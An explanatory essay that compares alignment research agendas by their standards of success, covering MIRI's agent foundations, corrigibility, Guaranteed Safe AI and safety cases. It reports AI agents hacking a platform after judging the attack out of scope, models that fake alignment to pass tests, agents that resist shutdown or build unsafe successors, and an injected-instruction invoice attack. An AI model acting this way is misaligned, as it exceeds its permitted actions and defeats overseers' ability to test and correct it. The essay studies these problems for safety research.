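# How the choice of success standard shapes alignment research agendas

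## What a standard of success is in alignment research

The field of AI alignment tries to create or modify artificial intelligence (AI) so that it meets intended behavior, goals and values (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). A modern AI model's behavior can differ from what its developers intend because they do not write it out rule by rule. They train the model on examples and feedback, and then find out what it does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a recent case involving AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Agents from the company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the attack fell outside the intended scope, but it favored continuing because the task was otherwise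 impossible and other agents were doing the same.

A success standard is the condition that a safety method must meet before its proponents would call it good enough. Alignment researchers agree far less on what would count as success than on what would count as failure. Some want a mathematical proof. Others would settle for strong evidence that catastrophe is very unlikely, or for several imperfect protections that are unlikely to fail together.

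A success standard is narrower than an account of how things should turn out for the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the broader kind of account in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He considers the problem solved if people build AI agents vastly better than human experts at thinking tasks, can safely get the main benefits of those agents, and avoid a "loss of control", in which AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes end up dominating the planet. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out some stricter conditions, such as permanent safety and "fully competitive safety", under which a careful developer can keep pace with extremely reckless rivals. Fully competitive safety would require a very low safety tax, which is the money, time or performance given up to make a system safe. Two researchers could accept this whole account and still disagree about the success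 standard, for example about whether a given method needs to be backed by a proof before anyone relies on it.

### Three questions

Standards differ in which situations a method has to cover, how much developers have to show before they use the system, and what they may assume about the system and its surroundings.

Ordinary machine-learning research mostly reports average performance, whereas a worst-case standard requires a method to work in every situation its assumptions allow, including unlikely ones. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looks beyond the average because a safety researcher learns more from the 0.1 percent of cases that failed than from a score of 99.9 percent.

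*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by Buck Shlegeris, separates several reasons to plan for the worst. One is that an adversary may be searching for flaws. If ten clever people check the plans of an AI that is trying to harm them, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that all ten miss, however rare such plans are. Training is not aimed at producing a dangerous model, so there the frequency of bad outcomes matters more than whether they are possible. If half the models that training might produce were safe, the odds of getting a safe one would be about even. Another reason comes from cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a code that is secure under that assumption will also be secure in easier conditions. A researcher can therefore adopt a worst-case standard without believing that the worst case is likely.

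In most safety engineering, the amount of evidence developers must provide depends on how bad a failure would be. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie adopts the underlying principle that evidence should grow with the severity and irreversibility of the possible harm. Navaie does not apply the aviation number to AI, because nobody has the accident statistics or well-defined failure modes needed to make it meaningful.

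*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety. It says the simplest evidence could come from extensive testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. However, a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of finishing that test without an intervention, and a tester who wanted 95 percent confidence would need about three million miles without one.

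The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them, and the old results would then no longer apply. Tests of AI models rely on a similar assumption, that the test situations resemble those in real use.

Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training or testing in order to pursue other goals later, threatens that assumption directly. If a model can tell a test from real use, passing many tests may show only that it recognized them as tests. Navaie notes that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. Some standards therefore forbid assuming that the model is honest, while others allow the assumption for present models or when separate evidence supports it.

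### Proof, probability and layers

A provable guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a specification, which is an exact definition of the desired behavior. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes such a proof as a 100 percent guarantee under its assumptions. A proof about an AI system's effects on the outside world needs a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. If that description is wrong, the system can be dangerous even when the proof contains no errors. Großmann grants that developers can specify narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions, but argues that reliably certifying a complex system across open-ended conditions is generally infeasible.

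High-probability safety requires developers to show that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated or implied bound. The usual way to show this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. This standard overlaps somewhat with provable guarantees, because Dalrymple and colleagues also count a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation as a guarantee.

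Defense in depth is the use of several protections, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Part of its appeal is that adding protections can make total failure much less likely. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a single technique fails with probability 0.01. Five such techniques that fail independently would all fail with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. This calculation doesn't hold if a single condition can defeat several protections at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

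Developers can mix these standards. Tegmark and colleagues note that a guarantee can apply to only some modules of a system, so a proof can cover one layer of a layered defense. A safety case can then cite the layers as evidence. Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues propose such a mixture in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The sketch relies on an "asymptotic guarantee", an argument that high performance in training implies at least approximate alignment. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining this guarantee with tests of the model's behavior and evidence about its internal workings. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, but they hope that independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws.

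### An agent that pays the bills

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent checks each invoice against purchase orders and sends money from the company's bank account, about 50,000 times a year. A fraudster might hide instructions to the agent inside an invoice. The agent might also go wrong without a fraudster, for example by paying doubtful invoices because its training rewarded keeping the invoice queue short. The disaster to avoid is a payment large enough to ruin the company.

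Someone who wanted a provable guarantee would start with the rule that no money leaves the account unless a human officer has approved the payee and the amount matches a signed purchase order. Engineers could put a small program between the agent and the bank, and prove that it never releases a payment that breaks the rule, whatever the agent sends, even if the agent is deceptive. The proof would assume that the agent has no other route to the bank and cannot forge a signature. The program would also let through fraudulent payments that satisfy the rule, such as an inflated invoice that matches an inflated order. One research question is therefore how to define "legitimate payment" mathematically. A harder one is whether anyone can prove such things about the agent itself, which is a large neural network, rather than about the small program.

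Under high-probability safety, the company would set a bound, such as a chance of less than one in 10,000 per year that the agent makes a ruinous payment. At 50,000 payments a year, that allows two ruinous payments per billion. To show this with 95 percent confidence from test payments alone, the company would need about 1.5 billion of them with no ruinous payment, equivalent to 30,000 years of business. Simulated payments are faster, but they help only if the simulation resembles the real work and the agent does not treat it differently. The safety case would therefore need other kinds of evidence, such as deliberate attacks by hired testers or an analysis of how the model reaches its decisions. The central research problem under this standard is how to estimate the frequency of an event too rare to observe.

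A company that chose defense in depth would train the agent to reject suspicious invoices, have a second AI model check each payment, require a person to approve large ones, and ask the bank to hold every transfer for a day. None of these layers needs to be perfect. The company would need to know how often each layer fails and how often several fail on the same payment, since one cleverly worded invoice might fool both the agent and the second model. Researchers would have to find out how to measure and reduce that overlap.

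The company could also do all of this at once. The small program and its proof would be one of the layers, and the safety case would cite the proof, the test results and the one-day hold.

### Time to correct mistakes

Unlike the other protections, which are meant to prevent bad payments, the one-day hold gives people time for error correction. Error correction means noticing a failure, finding its cause and repairing it before it does irreversible harm. The correction window is the time between the first sign of a failure and the point at which harm becomes irreversible. If the agent sends a fraudulent payment at three in the afternoon and a clerk spots it at nine the next morning, the company has six hours left to cancel it before the money leaves.

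Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, worked out when this kind of repair makes average performance good enough. In *Low-stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on new data takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is a system whose total loss, compared with a fully aligned one, grows no faster than ρk√T. Suppose the company caps each payment at $10,000 and the agent makes 200 payments before retraining takes effect. Then ρk, the damage possible before a correction, is $2 million. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average loss per payment is ten times smaller after a million payments than after ten thousand.

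The proof of this bound covers only convex problems, roughly those in which every downhill path leads to the same lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects, on informal grounds, that a similar bound holds there. The argument also requires that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize control faster than people can retrain them. If one decision can ruin everything, ρ is as large as the total value at stake and the bound is useless. Christiano therefore treats low-stakes alignment and the handling of catastrophes as separate problems.

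How much time people will have depends partly on takeoff speed, how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes many years, developers can watch weaker systems fail and improve their methods before stronger ones arrive. If it takes weeks, they may get few such lessons, and some researchers expect only a single try that counts. Carlsmith's definition of loss of control also depends on whether problems get corrected, because it covers cases where AI systems misbehave on a large scale and humans and better-behaved AIs fail to correct the problem.

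### Six research programs

Six programs between them cover the range of standards:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, sought mathematical understanding through agent foundations, which is research on what rational agency, belief and goals are, done before any particular system is built.
- Guaranteed Safe AI, the program that Dalrymple and colleagues named, seeks proofs or quantitative bounds relative to a world model.
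- The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that survive the worst case their designers can construct.
- Researchers who write safety cases adapt a practice from aviation and nuclear power to argue that catastrophe is improbable.
- A fifth group works with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. AI companies tie the results to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. Closely related is control, the aim of preventing catastrophe even if a model is trying to cause one.
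- Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, rely on defense in depth.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers about 70 agendas and labels many of them by how hard a version of the alignment problem they are meant for. These six suit a comparison because each has a recognizable standard and a body of published work to compare with that standard. Some pairs among them also share an assumption but differ in their standard. For example, Arb Research places both Guaranteed Safe AI and control in its "worst-case" category, for worlds in which AI systems commonly seek power and deceive their developers from the start. Guaranteed Safe AI researchers try to prove that a system's outputs are safe, while control researchers design procedures for getting useful work out of a model they do not trust.

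## MIRI and the demand for mathematical understanding

MIRI held that researchers should understand a mind mathematically before anyone builds it. The nonprofit, first called the Singularity Institute, originally aimed to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He abandoned that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment.

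For years MIRI also ran an annual conference and taught rational thinking. By 2013 it had handed most of this work to other organizations, taken its present name and decided to concentrate on mathematics. MIRI (2013) divided the open questions about safe AI into philosophy problems and math problems. The philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely. MIRI hoped they would in time become mathematical, as the concept of information did when Claude Shannon defined it.

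Several of MIRI's reasons for pursuing mathematical research were practical. Few people could do good strategic research on AI risk, whereas a mathematician could quickly grasp a well-stated problem and enjoy it without sharing MIRI's worries. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. A small workshop cost only about $5,000. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, a record of an October 2013 discussion with people from the grantmaker, adds that nobody else would start the technical work and that some strategic insights would come only from doing it. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, MIRI published about as much of this research that year as in all earlier years combined.

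### Why understanding should come first

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave the fullest statement of the standard. It argued that even extensive testing cannot justify confidence in a smarter-than-human system, because such a system may find strategies its designers never imagined. As a small example, it described two researchers who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm arrived at a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

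Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know precisely what problem a system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. Theorists can work on the first question in advance, but the second has to wait until the system exists. Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but engineers can use the description to understand what a practical program approximates, and therefore why its shortcuts ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence.

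Yudkowsky reached a similar position through computer security. He borrowed the term "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who begins *The Security Mindset* (2008) with a story about a toy ant farm. The box contained a card for ordering live ants by mail. Schneier's friend was surprised that a company would mail ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would mail them to anyone a customer named.

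MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, contrasts the security mindset with "ordinary paranoia", the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinary paranoid who fears that an intruder will read the password file encrypts it and hides the key. Someone with a security mindset tries not to depend on the file staying secret, so they have the computer store only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that lets it check a password but not recover it. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because an intruder who has found two of them can probably read the whole disk. Because of such common-cause failures, Yudkowsky wants one primary defense that is "supposed to just work", with further layers only as fallbacks.

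He applied the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him an AI was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight, he answered that the designer should not have to guess. He said the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement, however quickly it came, and wait for a programmer's approval. He also thought no AI should run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded, even if the designers were confident the search would fail.

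### How the standard chose the problems

There was already a mathematical theory of an ideal agent. Such an agent considers every world that fits its observations, gives each a probability, and picks the action with the best expected result. Soares and Fallenstein looked for places where this theory breaks down for a real machine, and found four:

- **Realistic world-models.** The theory puts the agent outside its environment. A real AI runs on hardware that is part of the world it reasons about.
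- **Decision theory.** The agent has to ask what would happen if it took each available action, but a deterministic program will take only one of them. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the copy is certain to make the same move.
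- **Logical uncertainty.** The ideal agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real one can know exactly how a program works and still not know its output.
- **Vingean reflection.** An AI that builds a smarter successor cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, or the successor would not be smarter. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The agenda also covered how to make agents tolerate their designers' mistakes and how to give those agents good goals. It left out program verification, the use of proofs to check software. Soares and Fallenstein considered this work essential, but many others were already doing it. They preferred neglected problems that allowed immediate progress and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI.

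### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty in Vingean reflection that they named the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the invoice-paying agent from the previous section acts only after proving, in a formal theory T, that an action is safe. T is a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. The agent is considering whether to replace itself with a faster successor that also acts only on proofs in T. It tries to reason that its own proofs are sound and the successor uses the same methods, so the successor's proofs are sound too.

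Löb's theorem blocks this argument. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". The theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency (that it contains no contradiction). Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Adding the assumption "φ is false" to T gives an enlarged theory that can prove that T has no proof of φ. T lacks a proof of φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, must be inconsistent. The added assumption therefore leads to a contradiction in T, which means that T proves φ.

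Now let φ be "paying invoice 4,017 is safe". The agent's attempt to approve its successor goes like this:

1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will pay the invoice only if it finds a proof of φ in T. So if the successor pays, □φ holds.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to show that if the successor pays, φ is true.
3. It therefore needs to get from □φ to φ, which requires a proof in T of □φ → φ.
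4. By Löb's theorem, T contains that proof only if it also contains a proof of φ itself.
5. The agent would have to be able to prove this payment safe on its own, and likewise every other payment the successor might make. It cannot rely on the general fact that the successor acts only on proofs.

Designers cannot solve this problem by choosing a theory in which it is provable that all the theory's own proofs are true. Such a theory would prove □φ → φ even when φ is "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove any action safe. Designers can instead give the agent a stronger theory than its successor's by adding to T the principle that whatever T proves is true. The agent can then trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the agent's own stronger theory. Each successor in a line built this way would have to reason in a weaker theory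 than the one before.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that practical AI systems would reason with probabilities and not only with formal proofs. They studied the logical version because engineers use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Researchers had also found that many of the same difficulties arose in early attempts at probabilistic logic. By 2014 they had partial solutions but no complete one.

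### Logical induction

MIRI had more success with logical uncertainty. In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated the digit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues worked out in *Logical Induction* (2016) what a reasoner with limited time should believe instead.

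"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50 percent. The reasoner sets the prices and has to buy and sell at them, while a slow deductive process publishes more proved sentences each day. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. "Efficiently computable" means the time needed to work out the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

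In symbols, let Pₙ(φ) be the price of sentence φ on day n, and let Dₙ be the set of sentences proved by that day. Let Xᵢ be the trader's purchases, sales and cash payments on day i. A world W labels every sentence true or false, and PC(Dₙ) is the set of worlds that respect the basic rules of logic and make everything in Dₙ true. W(X) is the value of a set of holdings in world W. A trader exploits the market if the set

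{ W(X₁ + … + Xₙ) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a market keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. Before then, the trader can be down at most $4.50, the price of nine shares. From day 10 on, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever, and the market fails the criterion.

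Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process, a computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. They then derived many properties of good reasoning from the criterion, usually by showing that a trader could get rich if a property were missing. For example, if a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so prices must eventually settle. If an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probability, often long before the deductive process proves them. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the reasoner learns to give about 10 percent to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n.

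A logical inductor, a reasoner that meets the criterion, also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. This partly addresses the worry behind the Löbian obstacle by showing how a reasoner can trust its later self. But the algorithm makes no decisions, so it does not settle which successor an agent should build. It also uses computing power very inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called it "ultimately impractical". Like Shannon's ideal chess player, it describes one kind of good reasoning without providing a usable machine.

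### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build a corrigible agent, meaning one that cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down. Programmers will probably not specify complex goals correctly on the first try, and an agent with the wrong goals usually has a reason to resist correction. If it maximizes a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, it will usually score higher by staying switched on. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to make an agent corrigible was reason enough to give up on a whole approach to AI.

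They wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive its programmers, and they rejected the obvious remedy of penalizing deception. They compared it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster whose design is going to burn the bread. An agent that still had a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways of doing so that fell outside the definition of deception.

To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they gave the agent a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent:

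1. shuts down if the programmers press the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it;
3. has no incentive to get it pressed;
4. builds only successors and subsystems that also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise maximizes U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_S if the button is pressed and U_N otherwise. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the agent will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm the programmers.

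Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, had suggested making the agent indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, U_S receives a correction that depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here E is the expected value. With the correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not the programmers press the button, so it will not give up any utility to change the odds of a press. It also shuts down on command.

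But the fourth requirement fails. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If it makes the machinery obey the shutdown button, it expects 99 from U_N and 0 from U_S. If it leaves that feature out, it saves a little time and expects 100 from U_N, but −1,000 from U_S because the machinery will not stop. The correction is 99 in the first case and 1,100 in the second, so even if the programmers press the button, the agent gets 99 for safe machinery and 100 for unsafe machinery. It would choose the unsafe machinery however large the penalty in U_S was.

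The second and third requirements fail more subtly. The agent in effect judges each action by what it would expect if the button stayed unpressed. Suppose U_N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm to press the button on tails, it expects 10, because an unpressed button now guarantees heads, so it builds the arm. In a more realistic setting, such an agent might do something destructive whenever events went badly, so that people would shut it down. If a mechanism pressed the button on heads, the agent would remove that mechanism, which breaks the second requirement.

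Soares and colleagues thought a better account of counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. They saw a deeper conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements, because an agent that only maximizes U_N will not devote resources to keeping its successors easy to shut down. They also had no definition of a safe shutdown for an agent halfway through constructing a building. They concluded that the shutdown problem remained open.

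### Too slow to finish

MIRI tried to bring its work closer to the systems companies were building. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that it would spend about half its research time on a second agenda, on advanced machine learning. The other half stayed with the 2014 agenda, which MIRI retitled "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish the two. A more speculative research effort in 2020 and 2021 did not succeed.

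MIRI changed its strategy in 2024 because, it now says, alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent catastrophe. It did not conclude that developers could manage with less understanding, since it expects humanity to get only one critical try at aligning a superhuman system. Instead, it began seeking more time to reach the understanding it thought necessary.

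MIRI now tries to persuade policymakers to halt the development of increasingly general AI, and alignment research is a fairly small part of its work. Its researchers have proposed an international agreement that would stop dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. They have also argued that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring safety.

### Agent foundations after 2024

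MIRI also parted ways with its agent foundations team. Some former members have continued independently, but a network that tried to raise money for them raised relatively little. Much of the visible work in 2025 and 2026 comes from researchers elsewhere working on particular problems from the old agenda.

Some researchers have changed the shutdown problem to make it more manageable. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the task further, to shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing such requests, because an agent whose actions are about to lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

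*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves exact corrigibility in a single round of a simplified off-switch game. Another theorem covers agents that act over many rounds and create further agents, the setting where utility indifference failed. When the agents' values and planning are slightly inaccurate, this theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that they break a safety condition. Such a bound is closer to the high-probability safety described in the previous section than to the complete absence of bad incentives that Soares and colleagues wanted.

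Other researchers work on agents that reason about themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory in which each agent predicts its own behavior along with its environment's. It builds on 2019 work by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Nada Amin comes from program verification, the field that the 2014 agenda left to others. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, she proposes that self-modifying programs should accept only modifications that come with proofs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, still cites the 2013 draft on the Löbian obstacle.

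### Did the mathematics reach real systems?

The main objection to MIRI's program is that it never addressed the systems that companies built. Its model of corrigibility assumes an agent that maximizes a utility function its programmers wrote down, but nobody writes such a function into today's neural networks. One reader raised a version of this objection in a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda* as soon as the agenda appeared. The reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. In the reader's view, safety and capability would have to develop together, and even a primitive prototype was "immensely valuable" for thinking about safety.

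MIRI replies that confusion about the basics is what makes the systems unsafe. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that people might build superhuman AI from methods they did not properly understand, and that such systems were unlikely to be aligned. Neural networks fit that description well, because their developers cannot inspect them to find out what goals training has produced. Soares and colleagues used their shutdown button to study an incentive that could arise in almost any agent with goals, however people built it. They never planned to install the button in a real machine, and they expected that an eventual theory of corrigibility would look nothing like their own framework.

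Ignorance about how these systems work is clearly dangerous, but this particular mathematics would not necessarily remedy it. Shannon's ideal player was useful because practical chess programs also searched trees of moves. Logical inductors have no comparable connection to trained neural networks, so a theorem about logical inductors gives a developer little reason to trust a particular model. The corrigibility work is more clearly relevant because its requirements make sense without the mathematics. A developer can test whether a trained agent resists shutdown, or writes software that ignores shutdown commands, without knowing whether the agent has a utility function.

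## Guaranteed Safe AI and the demand for proof

MIRI wanted people to understand a mind mathematically before they built one. Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI have a narrower requirement. They would use a powerful model that nobody understands, as long as its actions take effect only after a much simpler program has verified a proof that they are safe enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named the approach in 2024. They compare AI to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Engineers later used a better theory of structures to bring the collapse rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect testing alone to make AI safer to a similar degree. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a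 day.

### Three parts and a bound

Besides a world model and a safety specification, a guarantee needs a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
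| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Rules in plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are easy to formalize | Randomized tests built from templates |
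| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognize human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
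| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or higher. Automated red-teaming, in which one program searches for inputs that make another misbehave, reaches only level 4. For formal proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length, and people then need to understand only the checker, not the proof. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by modeling its sensors very rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

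The guarantee itself is a statement about probability. Let π be the AI's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses actions, and let m be the world model. For each state and action, m gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It gives a set because modelers often know that something can happen without knowing how likely it is. For a harm H and a bound ε, the guarantee is:

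P(H | π) ≤ ε for every P that m allows.

Under the model, the probability of the specified harm is at most ε. Proving that the harm never happens is the case where ε is zero.

The guarantee is relative to the model m, so it is weaker if m might be wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy never causes the harm in n steps, and the model has at most a probability δ of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the policy will then avoid the harm in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a minute, with δ equal to one in a million, this lower bound is 99.86 percent over a day but only 59 percent over a year. Developers can limit this decline by verifying a system for a short period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

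### A controller for a power grid

Balancing supply and demand on Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds high-risk research. Suppose an AI takes over part of this balancing, controls large batteries, and can switch off whole districts in an emergency. The grid's current normally alternates at 50 hertz, and this frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. At 48.8 hertz, automatic switches start cutting off customers.

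The world model has to predict the frequency. If a power station fails and nothing replaces it, the frequency f falls at roughly this rate:

df/dt = −50 × L / 2E

Here L is the lost power in gigawatts, and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machinery, in gigawatt-seconds. If E is 150 and L is 1.5, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second. Batteries that take four seconds to respond and then replace the lost power will stop the fall at 49.0 hertz. The model can allow for a loss of up to 1.5 gigawatts at any moment without predicting which station will fail or when.

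The specification might require at most a one-in-a-million chance that the frequency falls below 48.8 hertz over the next day. This is a level 3 specification, since frequency is easy to define and measure.

For the verifier, a direct proof about a neural network may be out of reach. Nora Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests using a neural certificate instead, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. One kind of certificate is a function B that gives every state of the grid a danger score and meets three conditions:

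1. B is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever the frequency is below 48.8 hertz.
2. At the start, B is at most one in a million.
3. In every state, and under every distribution the model allows, the AI's next action does not raise the expected value of B.

B then behaves like the money of a gambler who plays only fair or losing games and cannot borrow. A gambler who starts with a millionth of a pound has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding a whole pound, so the grid has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching a dangerous state. A second neural network can search for B, and the verifier only has to check the conditions.

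All three parts could still contain errors that the check would miss. Suppose the modelers forgot that many rooftop solar panels disconnect themselves when the frequency drops quickly. If a 1.5-gigawatt station failed, another 0.5 gigawatts of solar power might then disconnect. The frequency would fall by 0.33 hertz per second and reach 48.67 hertz before the batteries responded, so customers would lose power even though the proof was correct.

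Another gap is that the specification covers only frequency, so the controller could meet it by blacking out a town every evening to reduce demand. Finally, the verifier might treat the neural network's arithmetic as exact, although the chip rounds its numbers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, warns in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this simplification makes the conclusions irrelevant.

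Dalrymple and colleagues would add a runtime monitor, which compares the real grid with the model's predictions and switches to a trusted backup controller if they disagree. In the solar example, a monitor could detect the unexpectedly fast fall within a second. That would leave about 2.6 seconds to correct it, which is no help if the backup relies on the same slow batteries. The monitor would work better for gradual errors, such as a change in demand over several months.

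### From gatekeeper to firewall

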